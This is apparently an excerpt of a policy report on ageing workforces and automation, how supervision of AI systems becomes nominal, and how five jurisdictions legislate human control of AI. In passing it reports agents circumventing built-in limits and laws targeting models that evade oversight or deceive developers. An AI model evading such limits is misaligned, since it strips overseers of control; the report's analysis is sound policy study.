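A factory will usually automate a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) expresses this as a rule. The factory automates when W/A is greater than P, where W is the wage, A is how much a worker produces compared with a machine, and P is the cost of renting the machine. Suppose a welder and a welding robot produce the same amount in an hour (so A is 1) and the robot costs $28 an hour. The factory keeps the welder at a wage of $25 an hour, but rents the robot if a shortage of welders raises the wage to $32.

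An ageing workforce can make welders scarce even if the total number of workers stays the same. People under about 55 do most of the physical work in factories, while older workers more often work in service and support jobs. A country with fewer younger and middle-aged workers for each older one therefore pays more for manual work, which gives its companies a reason to buy robots and its engineers a reason to invent new ones.

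Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether ageing countries adopt more robots, using data from 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the expected change, from 1990 to 2025, in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. Where that ratio was expected to rise by ten percentage points more, companies added about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. The result was similar when they predicted ageing from past birth rates, which later robots cannot have affected.

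Ageing countries bought more robots and automatic machine tools but not more computers, and the data end before modern AI, so the pattern may not extend to AI. They also patented and exported more automation equipment, so a country with plenty of workers may use robots that companies developed because of a shortage elsewhere.

### Whether AI follows the same pattern

Nguyen (2026), in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, looked for a similar effect in surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries. Nguyen used a language model to identify 1,656 firms whose descriptions of their recent innovations showed that they had adopted AI, robots or other automation. A rise of ten percentage points in the old-age dependency ratio, which compares the number of older people with the number of working age, raised a firm's chance of adoption by about 0.6 percentage points. That is a large increase, given that only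 1.9% of firms had adopted such technology.

The evidence is weaker for AI alone. Only 221 firms mentioned it explicitly, and the link with ageing was only marginally significant once Nguyen controlled for income, internet use and the type of firm. In advanced economies, which include most of the countries in the AI race, even the broader measure showed no clear effect. One reason may be that these countries all have fairly old populations, so ageing varies little between them. Nguyen also suggests that competition and business strategy matter more there.

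*Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026) measured shortages directly and found that about 4.2% of German firms that had struggled to fill vacancies in 2017 started using AI soon afterwards, compared with 2.1% of other firms. After allowing for other differences, five unfilled posts raised a typical firm's chance of adopting AI from 2.4% to about 4.6%. Only 86 of the 2,973 firms had adopted AI, but later surveys covering the years up to 2024 gave similar results.

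The German link was strongest when firms lacked graduates or people trained in science, engineering and computing. These are often the people best able to notice an AI system's mistakes. The study did not measure supervision, but it gives the best reason to think that the same shortage might both lead a firm to adopt AI and leave the firm without competent supervisors.

Ageing can also slow AI adoption. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that across 15 European Union countries, industries with a larger share of workers under 25 or over 49 used less AI. They suggest that workers aged 25 to 49 have useful experience and less fear of losing their jobs. The pattern was weaker in industries with more work that AI could do.

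AI also threatens different jobs than robots do. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds that younger workers are the most exposed to automation by AI. Automating their work could help a country with few young people, but future supervisors learn the work in junior jobs.

### Japan, South Korea, China and Germany

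The table compares four ageing countries with the United States. Population figures are approximate. The robot figures come from *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* and *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, both from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body.

| Country | People aged 15–64 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | Robots installed in 2025 | Policy |
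|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 74 million, falling since the 1990s | 446 | 36,000 (down 19%) | Raise productivity, partly with AI |
| South Korea | 36 million, falling since about 2020 | 1,220 | 30,000 (down 1%) | A smaller army with more drones and robots |
| China | 970 million, falling since about 2015 | 166 | 354,000 (up 20%) | Put AI into factories and robots, using Chinese technology |
| Germany | 53 million, falling since the late 1990s | 449 | Under 25,000 (down 8%) | Attract skilled migrants and encourage later retirement |
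| United States | 220 million, growing slowly | 307 | 38,500 (up 12%) | Lead the world in AI |

Robot density mostly fits the shortage argument, since South Korea, Germany and Japan all have more robots per worker than the United States. South Korea leads even though its working-age population began to fall only recently. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that current and future ageing predicts robot use, while past ageing does not. Companies seem to invest for the workforce they expect to have. South Korea also has large electronics and car industries, which use many robots.

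Robot installations in 2025 fit the link with ageing less well. They fell in Japan and Germany, although neither population had become younger, and rose in the United States. Companies buy robots in waves, often when carmakers build new factories, so demographic change explains little of the change in installations in a single year.

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects labour shortages to keep driving demand. But the IFR's president credited China's success to a national robotics strategy begun ten years earlier. Chan's testimony to a US congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), gives other reasons for China's interest in putting AI into machines. Chinese companies have less computing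 power and capital than American ones but strong supply chains for electronics and batteries.

Japan has the clearest shortage. The OECD reports unemployment of 2.5% and cites a mid-2025 central bank survey that found one of the worst labour shortages in three decades. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan* describes AI as part of the answer. It may be a small part, because *The Impact of Aging and AI on Japan's Labor Market* (Asao, Seitani and colleagues, 2025) found that Japanese workers do fewer of the tasks that AI affects than workers in other advanced economies do.

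Japan's care homes show how a labour shortage can directly reduce human supervision. Private care homes must usually employ at least one carer for every three residents. Since 2024, the government has let some homes that use sensors and other labour-saving technology employ 0.9 carers instead. The cut is small, and these homes must show that care has not suffered.

### Armies that run out of recruits

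A company short of workers can turn down orders, but an army has less choice because the force it needs depends on its enemy. South Korea faces a North Korean army of more than a million. *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026) reports that the number of 20-year-old men available for service in the South fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, and that the defence ministry expects 120,000 by 2043.

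The ministry plans to fill much of the gap with machines. In *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, a Korean article on the shrinking draft, Song (2026) reports that the ministry wants about 30 times as many drones by 2040. It also hopes to cut the number of soldiers guarding the border with the North from about 22,000 to 6,000. Soldiers now watch the fence continuously. Under the plan, AI would detect anything unusual and mobile troops would respond.

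People would still fill most of the gap. The ministry expects its total workforce, including civilians and part-time reservists, to fall only from about 560,000 to 500,000. Career soldiers would make up 63% of active troops, up from 40%. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) describes a proposal to cut ordinary service from 18 months to ten while expanding the corps of technical specialists. Ten months leaves little time to learn to supervise a complicated system, so the specialists would do most of that work.

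Militaries also have motives other than demography for automating. AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) reports that the military plans to produce 110,000 drones by 2029 in response to the North. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) describes an exercise in October in which drones and robots crossed dangerous ground ahead of the troops. The army said this would expose fewer soldiers to danger, which would be a good reason to use robots even without a shortage of recruits.

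Japan's armed forces are all volunteers, and in the year to March 2024 they recruited about half the people they wanted. They are planning a coastal defence that relies on large numbers of unmanned aircraft and boats. Ukraine's shortage comes mainly from the war. The country lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024, and in January 2026 its defence minister said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave.

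Most Ukrainian attack drones have needed a pilot each, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a crew of three in one unit used software from the company Swarmer to launch several drones together. The same mission would otherwise have needed nine people. The drones divided some of the work among themselves, but a person still authorised the attack.

Unmanned systems also need many people on the ground. Song (2026), in *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, a later article in the same series, gives the example of the American MQ-9 Reaper, which needs a pilot, a sensor operator, and people to maintain the aircraft and its communications. South Korean industry was already short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, so the army will have to compete with companies for people with similar skills.

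### When supervision becomes nominal

Robotics researchers use a figure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. They divide the time a machine can safely run alone by the time it then needs from a person, and add one. A drone that can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of ten.

When systems alert a supervisor to problems they detect, the supervisor's workload is the number of systems multiplied by the alerts each one raises per hour and the minutes needed to check an alert. If each camera on a border raises two alerts an hour, nearly all caused by animals or the wind, and a proper check takes two minutes on average, each camera adds four minutes of work an hour.

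| Cameras per supervisor | Alerts per hour | Checking time needed per hour | Average wait before a check starts | Time available per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 14 | 28 | 56 minutes | 28 minutes | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 30 | 60 | 120 minutes | Keeps growing | 1 minute |
| 100 | 200 | 400 minutes | Keeps growing | 18 seconds |

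With 14 cameras, the supervisor has just enough time to check every alert. But if alerts arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others, the average alert waits 28 minutes, by which time an intruder could be far away. Supervision can therefore fail even when the supervisor has time to check every alert. A 28-minute wait would do no harm if the alerts were about unusual invoices.

With more than 15 cameras, the supervisor has to ignore some alerts or rush the checks. With 100, the supervisor has 18 seconds per alert, about as long as Israeli officers said they often spent checking a name flagged by Lavender, an AI targeting system.

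Better technology can solve this problem by reducing alerts. If each camera raised one alert every five hours, a supervisor could watch 100 cameras with the same workload that ten created before. But engineers can achieve this either by teaching the system to tell deer from people or by making it less sensitive, so that it also misses more people. An army short of supervisors will be tempted to do the second, because it is quicker and the missed intruders do not appear in any record.

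A country that automates because it lacks workers can still have enough people to supervise the machines properly, since supervising machines usually takes far fewer people than doing the work by hand. If each supervisor watches ten cameras, 1,000 cameras need 100 supervisors at a time, or about 500 to cover every hour of the week. That is less than a tenth of the 6,000 soldiers South Korea hopes to keep on the border.

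Human supervision may become harder to maintain if the number of machines grows much faster than the number of people watching them. If South Korea had 30 times as many drones but only three times as many operators, each operator would have ten times as many to handle. Whether they could cope would depend on how long the drones could safely fly unattended.

Having enough people on duty does not guarantee good supervision. In February 2021, a North Korean man swam to South Korea's east coast. Military cameras recorded him ten times and alarms sounded twice, but soldiers failed to act on the first eight sightings. The army had the equipment and the staff, but the staff had grown used to false alarms.

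### Automation without a shortage

American companies are adopting AI quickly without an obvious general shortage of workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) puts private American investment in AI at about $286 billion in 2025. In November 2026, American employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October, and hiring had stalled. Lower costs and the fear of falling behind competitors explain the adoption of AI better than a labour shortage does. If a shortage were the main reason, companies' interest in AI should have fallen when hiring stalled.

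The United States is not a perfect test, however. Its population is ageing too, with the share aged 65 and over due to rise from about 17% in 2022 to 23% by 2050. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November, so some employers may still have struggled to find workers with particular skills. AI adoption could also be partly responsible for the weak hiring and lack of vacancies.

Countries can also respond to a labour shortage by admitting migrants instead of automating. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research on American farms, which adopted harvesting machines after the government ended a programme for seasonal workers from Mexico. In the 1980s, metalworking plants automated more in cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants. Governments that admit fewer migrants are therefore in effect choosing more automation.

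Later retirement and more jobs for women can also ease labour shortages. Japan's female employment rate reached a record 55.1% in the year to May 2025. *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn't Have to Be Economic Destiny* (Anand and Noureldin, 2025) estimates that higher employment, better use of resources and AI could together more than make up for the economic cost of the country's ageing.

South Korea could also conscript women. Park reports that six in ten respondents supported this in an August poll, though the think tank that ran the poll belongs to a party that wants to discuss the idea. The conscription agency says it is not officially considering the change.

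### What shortages explain

Labour shortages explain part of the pace of automation, especially in factories and in South Korea's army, but much less about why people might lose control of the machines. A country with too few workers has a reason to buy machines, but it stops supervising them properly only if it also decides that supervisors cost too much, or if it cannot find people with the right skills. Companies in countries with plenty of workers are also tempted to save on supervisors' pay.

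The best evidence for a direct link comes from the German firms that lacked graduates. Researchers could test the link by asking such firms how many systems each employee supervises and how long each check takes. If firms with unfilled technical posts had more systems per supervisor and caught fewer errors, shortages would explain some loss of control as well as faster adoption.

Governments could also limit how many AI systems one person may supervise, just as many of them limit how many small children one nursery worker may look after. South Korea's AI law requires human oversight of high-impact systems but doesn't limit how many one person may oversee. Such a limit would be hardest to accept for a country that was short of skilled staff and whose rival had no limit.

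## How governments write human control into their rules

The main AI laws of the European Union, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea set no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. But all five governments treat AI as something that people make and use, so a person, company or public body has to answer for what it does. They differ on who must be in control, which systems they must control, what control involves and what happens to those who fail to exercise it.

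| | Who must be in control | Of which systems | By what means | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | People appointed by the organisation that uses the system | A list of high-risk uses | Understanding, overriding and stopping the system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China | Users, within limits set by the state | Mainly services offered to the public, and now agents | Registration, labels, security checks and permissions | Depends on the law; 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for misusing personal data |
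| United States | Developers, under California and New York law | The most powerful models | Published safety plans and incident reports | $1 million per violation in California, $3 million in New York |
| Japan | Nobody in particular | All AI | Guidance and advice | None |
| South Korea | Companies that provide the system | High-impact AI | A risk plan and human supervision | About $20,000 |

### The European Union

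The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision on human oversight, lists what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to spot faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- bring the system to a safe stop.

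The Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

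These duties cover most of what an overseer needs, including information, skill and authority, but they set no minimum time for reviewing a decision. A court could still find that spending five seconds on each case was not effective oversight.

A stop button may not be enough to control an agent that can work around restrictions. An explanatory passage of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, says that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that the systems themselves cannot override. OpenAI's agents got around limits of this kind in July 2026, so keeping agents under control may take better engineering as well as legal duties.

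Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that national authorities and the European Commission share enforcement of the Act. Both providers and deployers risk the fines in the table, according to *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company with worldwide sales of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the oversight duties for uses such as hiring and emergency dispatch do not apply until December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until the duties take effect, Europeans rely mainly on the EU's 2018 data protection law, which restricts important decisions made by a machine alone and usually lets people ask for a human to intervene.

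Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 lists loss of control as one of these risks. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market.

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that the EU excluded military AI because it considers international law a more suitable framework. The Act will therefore require a supermarket that ranks job applicants with AI to have someone who can override the ranking, but it places no requirements on an army that ranks bombing targets with AI. The limits of the exemption are also unclear. Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, and that other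 laws may narrow the exemption.

### China

China regulates AI through many separate rules. *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026) lists binding laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Companies must register algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since 2023, generative AI services that could do the same have also needed a security assessment before opening to the public. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

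These duties let the state decide which services companies may offer and hold the companies responsible for what those services produce. They do much less to help users understand or correct a system. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the Communist Party's focus on information content unwavering.

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. The guidelines come closer to Europe's idea of oversight. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers should separate decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with permission, and decisions it may make alone. Users keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over all three. In sensitive sectors,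 regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and may require registration, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, companies will mostly assess themselves.

The phrase "under human control" has also become common in Chinese policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used it to describe the main aim of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, China Daily reports. A third version of the framework, issued in September 2026, focuses more on AI agents. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law professor Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Xi Jinping has called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, which campaigns for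 an international halt.

The phrase does not specify which people are in control. The May guidelines give users the final decision only within the limits of the law, social morality and "mainstream societal values", which the Party largely defines. The guidelines also encourage the use of agents in courts, policing and the guidance of public opinion. In these settings, the user who makes the final decision is an official, and the person affected may have no way to challenge it.

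The state's control over companies is much firmer. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, moved to disable customised humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before new rules took effect on July 15. Few governments could count on companies of this size to give up a feature before the deadline. The state gained control over these agents, but users lost theirs because they could no longer use them.

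Under a new opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider must take relative to the user.

### The United States

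The United States has no general federal law requiring human control of civilian AI. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use AI for decisions with serious effects. The memorandum does not bind companies or cities.

California and New York have gone furthest in regulating developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. All covered developers must normally report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar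 but allows only 72 hours for reporting.

Both laws address loss of control directly, whereas Article 14 of the EU's Act addresses it only for the use of each system. But the two laws let developers decide how much control is enough. A company could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. California's definition of an incident could also exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It covers loss of control that injures or kills someone, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack injured nobody, and lawyers could argue about whether it met the second test.

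Neither law helps people whom a less powerful system treats unfairly. Older anti-discrimination laws do, and several states and cities have added rules on automated hiring. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require many companies that let AI replace human judgement in hiring to tell applicants about it and, in many cases, to let them opt out.

### Japan

Japan's 2025 AI law mainly aims to increase the use of AI. It calls on companies to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). It lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible harms, but does not require human oversight or impose fines.

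In Japan, companies must cooperate with the government's measures, and the government can investigate harm, issue guidelines and give advice. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government may also publish the names of companies that violate their obligations. The law does not expressly mention this power, but it allows "other necessary measures". Under guidelines from 2024, businesses should consider involving a person in decisions at suitable points, so that AI does not decide unfairly by itself.

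Guidance can work in Japan, especially when other laws back it up. In 2019, the job site Rikunabi was using an algorithm to predict which students would turn down job offers, and selling the predictions to employers. The company closed the service within weeks of the news breaking. The privacy regulator told it to improve its handling of data, and the labour authorities also intervened. But a foreign developer with few Japanese customers might ignore the same advice, because it would have less of a reputation to lose in Japan than a well-known Japanese company.

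### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in certain fields that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. The list in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) includes energy, health care, nuclear safety, job and loan assessments, and decisions by public bodies. Companies first judge whether a system is high-impact and can ask the science minister to confirm, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

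Providers of such systems must manage risks, explain decisions, protect users and keep records. They must also ensure "human management and supervision", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) translates it. The Act has no list of abilities like the one in Article 14, although the government has published practical guidelines. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that companies need only "make efforts" to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

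The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Act is about $20,000, according to Foley & Lardner's *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill*. A company that neglects supervision can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. For a large company, the order itself or the bad publicity would matter more than the fine. Before the Act took effect, Korean critics called the draft rules "effectively unregulated", while others said they would hurt competitiveness (Lee, 2025, *S. Korea*).

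### One agent under five sets of rules

Suppose a supermarket chain buys an AI agent that reads 10,000 job applications and invites 500 people to interviews. It rejects a qualified woman because it treats the two years she spent caring for a parent as a sign of unreliability. The local ambulance service uses another agent to rank emergency calls. It ranks a man's heart attack below a broken wrist, and his ambulance arrives 20 minutes late.

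| | The rejected applicant | The late ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | From December 2027, the chain must tell her about the AI and have a trained person able to override it | The ambulance service has the same duty to appoint capable overseers |
| China | She can ask for an explanation and refuse an important decision made by AI alone | Regulators may require testing, registration or a recall |
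| United States | She can sue if the result is illegal discrimination; some states add more rights | Ordinary negligence law applies, but many states partly protect emergency services from lawsuits |
| Japan | Existing employment and privacy laws apply, with guidance on AI | Existing law on negligence by public bodies applies, with guidance on AI |
| South Korea | The agent's supplier must provide for human supervision, and she can refuse a fully automated decision | The agent may count as high-impact AI in health care or public decisions |

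The EU's rules most clearly cover software that informs a decision made by a person. In the Commission's examples, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can ignore the ranking, while software that only schedules interviews is not (European Commission). Software that ranks emergency calls is high-risk even when a human call-taker makes the decision, but software that transcribes them is not (European Commission). South Korea's list does not name emergency dispatch.

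South Korea also places its duties on companies that provide AI or build it into their services. A supermarket that only uses the agent to choose its own staff appears to have no duty to appoint an overseer, although it knows the most about how its managers treat the results. In Europe, both the supplier and the supermarket would be accountable.

Some laws apply only when a machine decides alone, so companies can avoid them by having an employee click "approve". One person would need about 21 working weeks to read 10,000 applications at five minutes each, but only a week and a half at 20 seconds each. California's regulations try to prevent token reviews by counting a person's involvement only if that person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that even a credit score can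 count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

The law can require the ambulance service to have a stop button and someone trained to press it, but stopping the agent is safe only if staff can still rank calls by hand. A service could comply with the law and still discover during a failure that nobody had practised this for years. Regular drills without the AI would be an easy way to find out in advance.

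### Whether required oversight improves decisions

The evidence that human oversight works is mixed, and most of it comes from studies of people working with algorithms rather than from tests of a law. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in claiming that there is no such evidence.

In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system (Gaudeul et al., 2025). They followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

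People can oversee a machine better when they have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault once produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were more likely to depart from the wrong scores than from correct ones, although they did not know about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could see the family's records.

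Human judgement can also make results worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. When managers overruled the test more often, the people they hired left sooner. The study did not measure fairness, so it does not show that the managers should never have intervened.

A Danish trial tested an AI system that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests (Blomberg et al., 2021). Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests the system flagged when they saw its alerts and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The system alone recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, so some of its advantage was lost when people had to act on its alerts.

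Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found across 106 experiments that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, routine human approval will probably catch fewer errors and introduce more. Having someone who can stop the system may still be worthwhile, because average accuracy does not measure rare disasters or deliberate misuse.

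Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 government policies that called for human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He proposes requiring public bodies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the planned oversight works, before they use it. The EU could do something similar by testing whether overseers catch deliberately wrong outputs. For example, an ambulance service might insert 100 practice calls with the wrong priority over a year and count how many its staff corrected.

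### Responsibility without power

Oversight can also give an organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator takes the blame to protect the technology and its makers, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's poor safety procedures, including its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Vasquez could have braked, but Uber had designed a job that required her to watch a machine that almost always drives correctly, which people do badly.

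A reviewer with 20 seconds per application has even less chance to prevent a mistake. The EU's rules reduce the danger by fining providers and deployers for failures of oversight and by requiring that overseers have authority and support, but an employer could still discipline the reviewer. The Chinese court's approach may protect users better in one respect, because developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Laws that only require a person's approval don't provide this protection.

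### The control each system leaves out

The EU's rules focus on operators and will make it easier for them to direct and stop the AI systems they use. The main gap is that the rules exempt AI used only for defence and national security. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exemption, so it is unlikely to govern the system that the country's army hopes to use to monitor the northern border.

China's government has strong control over companies, but its citizens have little control over how the government uses AI. An agent that officials use to censor criticism or identify protesters can be fully under human control and still leave the people it affects powerless.

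In the United States, the federal government has few legal means to make developers keep civilian AI under control, and the two state laws rely heavily on developers' own plans. Japan's AI law gives its government the least power to compel developers or users. A Japanese hospital may supervise its AI very well, but it would break no AI-specific rule if it were careless.

None of the five gives people collective control over the pace of AI development. The EU can remove a dangerous model from its market, and China can refuse to register a service, but a developer can usually keep working on the next model or offer the current one elsewhere.

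## Whether rules survive competitive pressure

Governments have a reason to soften their rules when developers can take their work elsewhere. Since January 2025, the European Union and the United States have both weakened rules on civilian AI, and officials in both places mentioned foreign rivals at the time. But late technical standards, compliance costs, party politics and lobbying explain much of the weakening, and lawmakers also passed several new rules over the same period.

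### How competition can loosen rules or spread them

Regulatory competition occurs when governments change their rules to attract or keep an industry that could grow elsewhere. If one country requires a year of safety tests and its neighbour requires none, a developer can save a year by moving. The stricter country may then shorten its tests to keep the jobs and tax revenue. This happens only if the industry can move cheaply and officials value it more than the protection they would give up.

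Strict rules can also spread. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because companies around the world often follow EU rules on matters such as privacy and chemicals. Bradford gives five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- Its government has the skill and legal power to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to make those rules strict.
- The rules protect people who will not move away, such as consumers.
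- Companies find it impractical to sell different versions in different places.

The last condition depends on costs. Suppose an oversight feature costs a company $20 million a year in Europe and would cost another $30 million elsewhere. If maintaining a separate version without the feature would cost $50 million, the company will use the European version everywhere. If a separate version would cost only $5 million, only Europeans will get the feature. If the company earns less than $20 million a year in Europe, it will leave.

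Some AI rules meet these conditions better than others. A hospital in Lyon cannot move its patients to Texas to avoid the EU's oversight duties, but hospitals in Texas have no reason to adopt those duties. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a rule about training could spread widely. The EU applies such rules to any model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained. The developer can still withhold the model, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of Llama that could interpret images. Regulatory competition should therefore put more pressure on rules for developers than on rules for users.

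### Why each state might drop its safeguards

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, explains how rivals could give up safeguards and gain nothing lasting. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy behind this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Officials who follow it believe that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would. They plan to win first and make rules later. The argument runs as follows:

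1. One government removes safety requirements so that its companies can move faster.
2. Its rival fears falling behind and does the same.
3. Any lead soon disappears, because knowledge spreads through published research, leaks, open models and people who change jobs.
4. Both governments end up with less oversight and no lasting advantage.

Alder and Birch, the companies in the freight example, lost their human approvals in much the same way. Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and arriving first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away, and rejects all three.

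The evidence that leads in AI do not last is good but limited. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But American companies were about three months ahead at the end of 2026. They stay ahead by making new advances as rivals copy earlier ones. An official could therefore accept everything Abiri shows about copying and still fear that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down.

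Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut approval times by 40%. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before reforms in 1992 to about 9.9 months in recent years. These cases show that a well-run procedure is faster than a badly run one, but a developer comparing countries may be able to choose one with no procedure at all. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early evidence about AI regulation, although the survey was about digital assets.

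One of Abiri's own examples suggests that rules can cause delays. A compulsory security assessment held back Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, by roughly six months, twice the American lead at the end of 2026. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates AI too, and notes that most leading Chinese models later passed the assessment within weeks.

The security argument is stronger. If knowledge spreads within months, so do its dangers, and a government that hurried to build a system useful for cyberattacks would soon face attackers who had one too.

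Abiri adds that the Regulation Sacrifice suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If so, officials may cite China to justify what they would have done anyway. Such statements show only that competition was a stated reason for a change. Competition caused the change only if the change would probably not have happened without it.

### What the European Union delayed, cut and added

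In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. It took effect on July 27, six days before most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the main changes:

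| Subject | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from August 2, 2026 | Duties from December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | Duties from August 2, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Companies must take measures to support it |
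| AI in machinery | Full high-risk duties | Separate machinery law, with similar duties to follow |
| Sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent | No specific ban on AI that makes them | Ban |
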